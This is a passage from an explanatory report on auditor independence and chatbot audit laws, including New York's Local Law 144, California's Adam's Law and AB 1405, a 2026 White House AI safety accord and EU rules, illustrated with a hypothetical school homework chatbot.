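Raji and colleagues collected evidence from several other markets. Most of it is observational, and so weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, but much of it agrees. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones and are less likely to return to an emissions station that failed them. Researchers have found similar pressure towards leniency in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and company accounts.

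Selling other services to a client seems to make an auditor more lenient. Financial auditors did worse work when a client had signalled that it might later buy other services from them. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed. The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron while Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. One study found, however, that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover. Even so, a firm paid to design the study helper's alert procedure shouldn't audit it, because any fault it found would be in its own work.

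An auditor's familiarity with a company is harder to deal with. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. The evidence for making auditors rotate is mixed. One study of rotating the lead partner on a financial audit found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that a new partner does notice past errors. A new auditor also has to learn the system from scratch. At the education company, an auditor in their second year already knows that the incident register leaves out unanswered alerts. Changing the lead auditor every few years while keeping part of the team is a reasonable compromise, though nobody seems to have tested it in chatbot audits.

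Management can also bias an audit by choosing what the auditor sees. Raji and colleagues cite a critical review of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory audits, which omitted several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. At 205 English hospitals, patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. So the study helper's auditor should choose the interviewees and the sample, and run some tests without notice.

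Auditors also need oversight. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Researchers compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with foreign auditors it could not, and found that those open to inspection did better work. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, which could decide on auditor rotation, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

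### New York's hiring audits

New York City was one of the first places to require audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8.

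The city's rules exclude an auditor who helped build or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose the auditor and pay for the audit. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very poor result can keep using the tool unless other discrimination laws forbid it.

In the first large check on compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide this themselves, and job applicants can't see how. An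 employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios may look better than those of hiring tools in general.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated employment tools. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, in part because it left auditors, vendors and employers to interpret key terms such as "independent auditor".

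*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, reviewed how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and received two in about two years. It looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, which misdirected most of them.

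Complaints can be a good way to decide whom to audit if people can see the harm. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. They also warn that people in poorer neighbourhoods report some kinds of problem less often. In New York, applicants rarely knew that software had rejected them, so they were unlikely to complain. A pupil whose distress alert went to a disconnected phone is similarly unlikely to know that it failed. A law on chatbot audits therefore needs to require a public list of the operators it covers and make someone responsible for checking those that receive no complaints.

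### Who can do the work?

Auditing the study helper takes knowledge of software, statistics, child psychology and company management. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. Neither background alone qualifies someone to judge a whole AI system, so the study helper needs a mixed team. The audit report should state who judged each part.

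An independent auditor still needs the right expertise. The US standards agency NIST had no stake in the face-recognition software it regularly tested, but for years it didn't compare error rates between demographic groups. It did so only after outside researchers had published their own audit. It then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST had the technical skill to make this comparison all along, but its tests were too narrow. People from the affected groups might well have raised the issue sooner.

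ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI management systems. The general standard for certification bodies already forbids them to sell management-system consultancy, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including on auditors' competence. An accreditation body can check a certifier against both standards. Accreditation helps a school decide whether to trust a certificate, but it doesn't cover skill in testing chatbots.

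Accountants are also moving into AI auditing. According to Desai, their US professional body, the AICPA, recently announced a joint service with AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents. The service combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with technical tests, and repeats the tests every quarter. Desai considers this promising but adds that better methods don't guarantee a credible result unless the people applying them are competent and independent.

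Public bodies are short of people too. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms themselves, and noted that one bill in Congress would have created 75 posts at the Federal Trade Commission to help. If few people can do the work, strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave almost nobody eligible. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked for or advised a large AI company would exclude many people who understand its systems. Requiring disclosure and a waiting period, such as two years, would exclude fewer of them.

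In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology surveyed proposals for organising this supply. Some would have independent auditors examine particular uses, while others would license private "independent verification organizations" to certify models against specific claims. Other options include a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors working inside AI companies. The Center warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

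Evidence from other fields suggests where each design would be weakest. If verification organisations compete, companies could choose the most lenient one, as happened with the car inspectors. Assessors who work inside a company would learn a lot but would also become friends with the people they assess. A single testing body would avoid competition, but its mistakes would affect everyone.

Government auditors may not be independent either, because even without a client to please, they may face pressure from a minister or president. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, covers the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

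An auditor's beliefs can also affect its independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI. Having views on AI risk should not disqualify an evaluator, since people with none rarely learn to test for it. But an evaluator should disclose its major funders and affiliations, and publish enough of its method for a sceptic to check the result.

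### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on the safety of the most advanced AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

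1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they "are operating as intended"
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

Having the external auditor report to a board committee is better than having it report to the managers who run the controls, because the managers can't soften the findings before the committee sees them. However, the third layer as worded covers operating effectiveness but not design effectiveness, so a company could pass with controls that were never adequate.

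The dispute since then has mostly been about the word "independent". Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, published methods and outside review of the assessors' work.

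Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the article discloses this. Another commercial auditor similarly argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both would probably gain from rules that only established firms could meet, so the qualifications they propose deserve close scrutiny. But their basic complaint is sound, and research on car inspectors and company accounts supports it independently of audit firms.

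On the other side of the dispute, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open whether laws may eventually make sense, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A voluntary approach can begin within months, and a detailed definition written too early might lock in poor methods. But the same companies would then write the standards, hire the auditors and judge whether the result was good enough.

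Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed in early December to each hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for their technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the criteria are due, which makes it difficult to agree on a meaningful scope or choose a firm with the right skills. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

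In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questions whether the approach of one signatory, Anthropic, to allowing independent evaluations of its models will create meaningful oversight. If a company can decide which evaluators get access, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

The accord covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, so it wouldn't require an audit of the education company. If the study helper's model comes from one of the six companies, the education company's auditor could ask for the results, but none of the four layers includes a promise to share them with customers.

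### The operators' case

Operators have reasonable objections to auditors they didn't choose. The study helper's logs contain children's accounts of abuse and self-harm, and its filter settings would help anyone trying to get round them. An auditor who also works for a competitor could carry ideas from one company to the other. These risks justify a strict confidentiality agreement that covers the pupils' messages, the filter settings and the source code, but not the findings. Raji and colleagues worry about agreements that cover findings. To protect the pupils, the auditor can read the logs on the company's own machines and take away only counts and a few disguised examples.

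Cost is a more serious problem for small operators. If an audit costs $60,000, an operator with 20,000 pupils pays $3 per pupil, while one with two million pays 3 cents. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive for smaller developers, it will leave gaps across the market, and wants the requirements to match the risk. A common fund, which could help with independence, could also help with cost if operators contributed according to their number of users. But large operators might object to paying for their competitors' audits, and the fund would need a way to stop small, dangerous products from getting a cheap audit just because they are small.

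Operators also complain about answering the same questions repeatedly. If 40 school districts each send an auditor, the education company's safety manager will spend the year in meetings instead of reading alerts. Medical-device makers had a similar problem with national regulators, and the Medical Device Single Audit Program now lets one audit serve several countries. It is one of the six schemes in Raji and colleagues' survey in which the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, and it too relies on accreditation.

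The 40 districts could similarly agree on criteria, draw an auditor at random from a list of accredited firms, pay it from a fund that the operators contribute to, and share one report. A district whose pupils use the helper differently, perhaps in a third language, would need a few extra tests. The districts would also depend on a single auditor's judgement, so they should spend part of the money on a second team to repeat some of the work.

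## What do laws on chatbot audits require?

California will soon require some chatbot operators to hire an outside auditor, though they may choose the firm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, setting rules for companion chatbots that children use. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to a California State Senate press release.

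The law builds on SB 243, which since January 2026 has required operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to keep a protocol for suicidal users. Levi, McTigue and Slawe (2025), in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, call SB 243 the first state or federal law on companion chatbots. Early versions of SB 243 also required third-party audits, according to the trade association TechNet, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new bill, *SB 1119* (2026). Legislators removed the audit requirement after companies objected to the cost and to disclosing proprietary information.

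In 2025 the legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it might amount to a total ban. Auditors would have struggled to confirm that a chatbot met that standard, because no number of good replies proves that a chatbot is incapable of harm. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures" against harmful replies.

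### Who the law covers

Both laws define a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a product can qualify even if nobody designed it for companionship. The Assembly committee says general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots.

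The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) lists the exceptions: bots used only for customer service or business purposes, bots that are features of video games, and stand-alone voice-controlled speakers. Adam's Law also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their own staff, but it has no similar exemption for schools.

An operator that keeps children out only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Writing "adults only" in its terms of service probably isn't enough. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. The Attorney General has proposed rules that reject self-declared ages when no signal establishes the user's age, as with many visits through a web browser. An operator can also skip the age checks and give every user the protections meant for children.

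### What operators have to do

The text of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), defines four "covered harms" that a child might suffer from using a companion chatbot:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights
- unlawful discrimination

From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risk of these harms before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each harm and describe the methods. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. It must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found.

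Earlier drafts would have required operators to assess how likely each harm was, how the risks differed between age groups, and "empirical data from actual use". The signed law has none of these requirements, so a company could apparently complete its assessment without examining its own logs. That is a serious loss, since the logs are the best place to find uses the company didn't plan for.

The final wording also seems to leave a gap for older products. An earlier draft required the assessment by 1 July 2027, but the signed law requires one only before a release or a substantial modification. Read literally, the law requires no assessment of a chatbot already on the market that day until the operator changes it substantially. Most operators update their chatbots often enough that this gap matters only briefly.

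Operators that admit children have further duties from the same date. Their crisis protocol must refer children to a crisis service if they need one. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. By default, the chatbot may not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

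The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. These include encouraging disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and helping the child get round parental controls. An auditor can check the one-hour limit by timing it, but two graders could easily disagree about whether flattery is "disproportionate to the context".

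### The child safety audit

The published law contains two versions of section 21814, which covers the audit. One applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the other is a fallback in case it doesn't. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 and, like most California statutes, should take effect on 1 January, so the fallback should not apply.

The fallback version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but the operative version does not. The legislature's summary of the bill still mentions perjury, so other accounts of the law may well repeat it. The operative version also omits the fallback's rules on auditors' independence and competence, and its requirement to describe the audit's methods, though AB 1405 covers much of this.

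An operator must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot launches later. It must then be audited every two years. It must also commission an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

A chatbot released in July 2027 could therefore run for 18 months before anyone outside the company examined it. Two years is also a long interval for a chatbot, given how soon most of the models in Facchini's bias test became unavailable. Switching to a new model would normally be a substantial modification, but the operator decides whether the risk has increased, and it avoids paying for an audit if it decides the risk has not. The next auditor should therefore read every assessment of no increased risk made since the last audit, and repeat some of the tests behind those assessments.

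The auditor's report must state whether the operator set up policies and practices for meeting the law's requirements, and whether it "adhered" to them. It must include:

- the policies for each requirement
- the measures against the covered harms, with documentation of the tests of whether they work
- the internal controls behind the child protections and the rules on privacy and advertising
- any material deviations from the law, with an explanation
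- a detailed assessment of the internal controls, including whether senior staff have responsibility for them and the power to act

The word "adhered" is useful because it requires evidence of what staff did, in addition to the written policy. But nothing in the list requires the auditor to talk to the chatbot. The auditor could describe the operator's own tests and still meet the requirement. The law also guarantees access only to "documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, and doesn't mention staff interviews or test accounts. Operators may restrict copying and note-taking, or make the auditor read everything on their premises. An auditor who wants to test the chatbot properly should settle the terms of access in the contract.

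### Who sees the result

The full report goes to the operator. Within 30 business days, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary of the findings. An officer must attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator must also post a "high-level summary" on its website.

The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with reasonable redactions for trade secrets and individual privacy. The report is then confidential, although the Attorney General may use it for enforcement. The Senate press release describes audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General", but the company submits only its own summary of the findings. A summary that left out something serious might not give the Attorney General cause to request the full report.

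Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit section, but they still have all the other duties. The text doesn't specify whether a parent company's revenue counts. Apps marketed purely as companions, which legislators discussed at length, may well fall below the threshold, so most early audits will probably cover general assistants from large companies.

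Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The law doesn't define which children are "affected" when an operator skips an audit. If an operator had 20,000 child users and a court counted them all, the penalty for one negligent violation could reach $100 million. Families can sue over actual harm from failures of the crisis protocol, the default settings and the other child protections, but not over a missing or careless audit.

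### Who may carry out the audits

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term includes any audit of internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law, so a child safety audit qualifies.

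Registered auditors may not have an interest in the client that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though they may be paid for the audit. They may not assess their own work, and people on the audit team may not look for a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who had material responsibility for the audited matter while employed by the client must wait 12 months before joining the team. An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law omits this ban.

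The report must give the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed AB 1405. The state treats licensed accountants as meeting the report and independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards and cover the required subject matter.

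The register is more like a trade directory than the accreditation that other industries require. Applicants list their certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their standard procedure, but they don't have to pass a test or show a finished audit. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate complaints and remove auditors, and auditing firms may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. No second team repeats a sample of the audits, as one did in the Gujarat pollution trial. Operators still choose and pay their auditors.

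The agency has until 1 January 2029 to open the register, which is also the deadline for the first child safety audits. AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting apply to registered auditors, so an operator could finish its first audit in December 2028 with an unregistered auditor. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but its operative text doesn't define that phrase. Legislators may not have intended this gap, and the agency could fix much of it by opening the register early.

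Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 together. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would give California its own auditing regime before national and international standards were settled.

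### How the audit changed on its way through the legislature

Adam's Law originally required a much stronger audit. The table compares the version the Assembly committee examined on 1 July 2026, a later draft, and the operative text.

| | Draft before the July hearing | Later draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every year, once the Attorney General had written rules | By July 2027, then every two years and before any substantial modification | By January 2029, then every two years and before modifications that raise the risk |
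| Auditor | Certified by the Attorney General | External and competent, under rules in the bill itself | Independent, with the details in AB 1405 |
| Auditor's question | Did the operator comply? | Did it "substantially" comply? | Did it establish and follow policies and practices to comply? |
| Full report | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, with a redacted copy for the public | The operator, and the Attorney General for cause |
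| Researchers | Could apply for audit data | Could apply for audit data | No provision |
| Small operators | Covered | Covered | Exempt until 2032 |

The change to the auditor's question is easy to miss. A company can follow sensible policies and still break the law, for example if its filter fails for a reason nobody foresaw. The auditor must still report material deviations from the law, which limits the effect of the change, but a summary could truthfully open by saying that the company follows its policies.

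Industry groups got much of what they asked for. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the audits "burdensome and ineffective" and wanted the legislature, rather than the Attorney General, to define the audits' role. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained of disproportionate costs. The state's society of accountants asked for an exemption from the audit rules, and AB 1405 gave its members a near exemption.

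TechNet argued that outside audits expose sensitive information and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing would. Nobody seems to have tested the safety claim on chatbots. The evidence from Indian factories suggests that it can be true when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. That is an argument for better audits, but under the final law companies still choose and pay their auditors.

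The Chamber's coalition had a better case against vague criteria. It objected that "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child" is nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in age and resilience, but that harm stayed in the law. The coalition also objected to a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies and asked for a list of specific conduct instead. The final text drops "sycophantic" and adds conduct such as romantic interest and excessive praise, which is easier to test.

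Child-safety groups mostly supported the bill but wanted it stronger. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that parents can't keep up with every new control, so companies should provide safe defaults and submit to outside audits. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on simulated affection or friendship with children. Two other groups wanted to add parts of a New York bill that built on the vetoed AB 1064. The campaign group Oakland Privacy had recommended audits every two years, so not every reduction was a victory for industry.

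Early in 2026, OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots with Common Sense Media, the charity whose institute later rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Other advocates objected both to the measure and to the way the two had proposed it, and one of them, Children Now, complained of "numerous loopholes". The partners halted the effort, but the legislature took the measure's framework as its starting point.

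### Would the study helper be covered?

The homework chatbot from the earlier examples might well legally count as a companion chatbot. It gives adaptive, human-like answers and remembers a pupil's recent work. The company's domain statement excludes companion role-play, but the legal test is whether the chatbot is capable of meeting social needs. If a lonely pupil can get it to chat about her day, and it can continue the conversation tomorrow, a court could reasonably decide that it meets that test.

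The company could answer that the helper keeps no information about feelings and turns conversations about them back to homework. Its boundary tests would then become legal evidence. It might also argue that homework is a kind of productivity, but the Assembly committee describes the relevant exception as covering "internal productivity", which does not easily cover a 14-year-old's chemistry exercise. TechNet complained that this definition is too broad, citing a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school work.

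If the law does apply, the company has several changes to make.

| Requirement | The study helper now | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of conversations by default | Keeps the school year, subjects and 30 days of exercises | Drop the exercises unless a parent turns memory on; the school year and subjects may qualify as "educational settings" |
| At most one hour at a time and two hours a day | 60 messages per conversation, open 16 hours a day | Add both time limits |
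| Controls for parents | Accounts from schools only | Let parents link an account |
| A parent's notice or a direct connection to a crisis line in an emergency | Gives the crisis line, then alerts the school or duty officer | Add a button that connects the pupil, or notify parents |

The company would almost certainly be too small to need an audit before 2032. After that, the auditor might be surprisingly lenient about its worst failure, which was that staff answered about a quarter of distress alerts late or not at all. The emergency rule doesn't require staff to respond, so a button that connected the pupil straight to a crisis line could be enough. Late or missing responses would count against the company mainly if it had written the ten-minute response into its own crisis protocol, because the auditor checks whether the company follows its policies. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise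 the company to promise less in that protocol.

Schools can already make the ten-minute response a condition of the contract and ask for an audit against it.

### A user group and four harms instead of a domain

Adam's Law sets the scope of the audit by user group and harm, much like the approach that seemed most workable for general assistants. It doesn't require the operator to declare a purpose, languages, channels or any other part of an operating domain. The closest equivalent is a public child safety policy, which describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents the covered harms.

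Because the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, an operator can't escape the law by declaring that its chatbot is for homework while advertising it as a friend. It also can't exclude a suicidal pupil's messages from the audit as off topic.

The disadvantage is that two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. One auditor might review tests of typed English and another might also cover Spanish, photographs and voice, yet both could report that the operator followed its policies. AB 1405 helps by requiring registered auditors to state the scope and limitations, but parents see only the high-level summary, which doesn't have to include either. The law also lets one audit cover a set of "comparable" chatbots without defining the word. If an operator put a typed homework helper and a talking cartoon version of it in one set, the auditor would need evidence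 that children treat the two alike.

An auditor can still ask for a domain statement. For a small operator with a single product, it would obviously belong on the first page of the report.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires independent audits only of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A general assistant with a built-in search engine could fall under this requirement, but a homework chatbot would not.

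Audits under European law are annual, and the company pays for them. Auditors are entitled to access to data and premises and to answers to their questions, which is far more than the documents that Adam's Law guarantees. They give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, they also make recommendations, and the company has a month to explain how it will follow them or why it won't. It must later publish the audit report, minus confidential material. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that these audits are expensive and create "a continuous loop of auditing". California's two-year interval partly addresses that complaint, but it also means relying on older findings.

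The AI Act of 2024 comes closer to an operating domain. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk often depends on its intended purpose. This means the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, including the context and conditions of use. Because advertising counts, a company that sold the study helper as a friend could not easily claim it was only for algebra. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, and a change of intended purpose can require a new assessment.

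Most chatbots are not high-risk under the Act, and the main requirement is that they tell people they are talking to an AI. In education, however, systems that evaluate what pupils have learned can be high-risk, including when the results steer further learning. The study helper doesn't grade, but it might still count as high-risk if it chose each practice question according to how well the pupil answered the last one.

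The company would then need a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements before the system goes on the market. For educational systems, the provider carries out this check itself, with no outside auditor. The rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

European law would require a company to write down the helper's intended purpose if the helper counted as high-risk. A company that also sold the helper in California could give the same document to its auditor there, who could use it to decide which languages, features and pupils to test.
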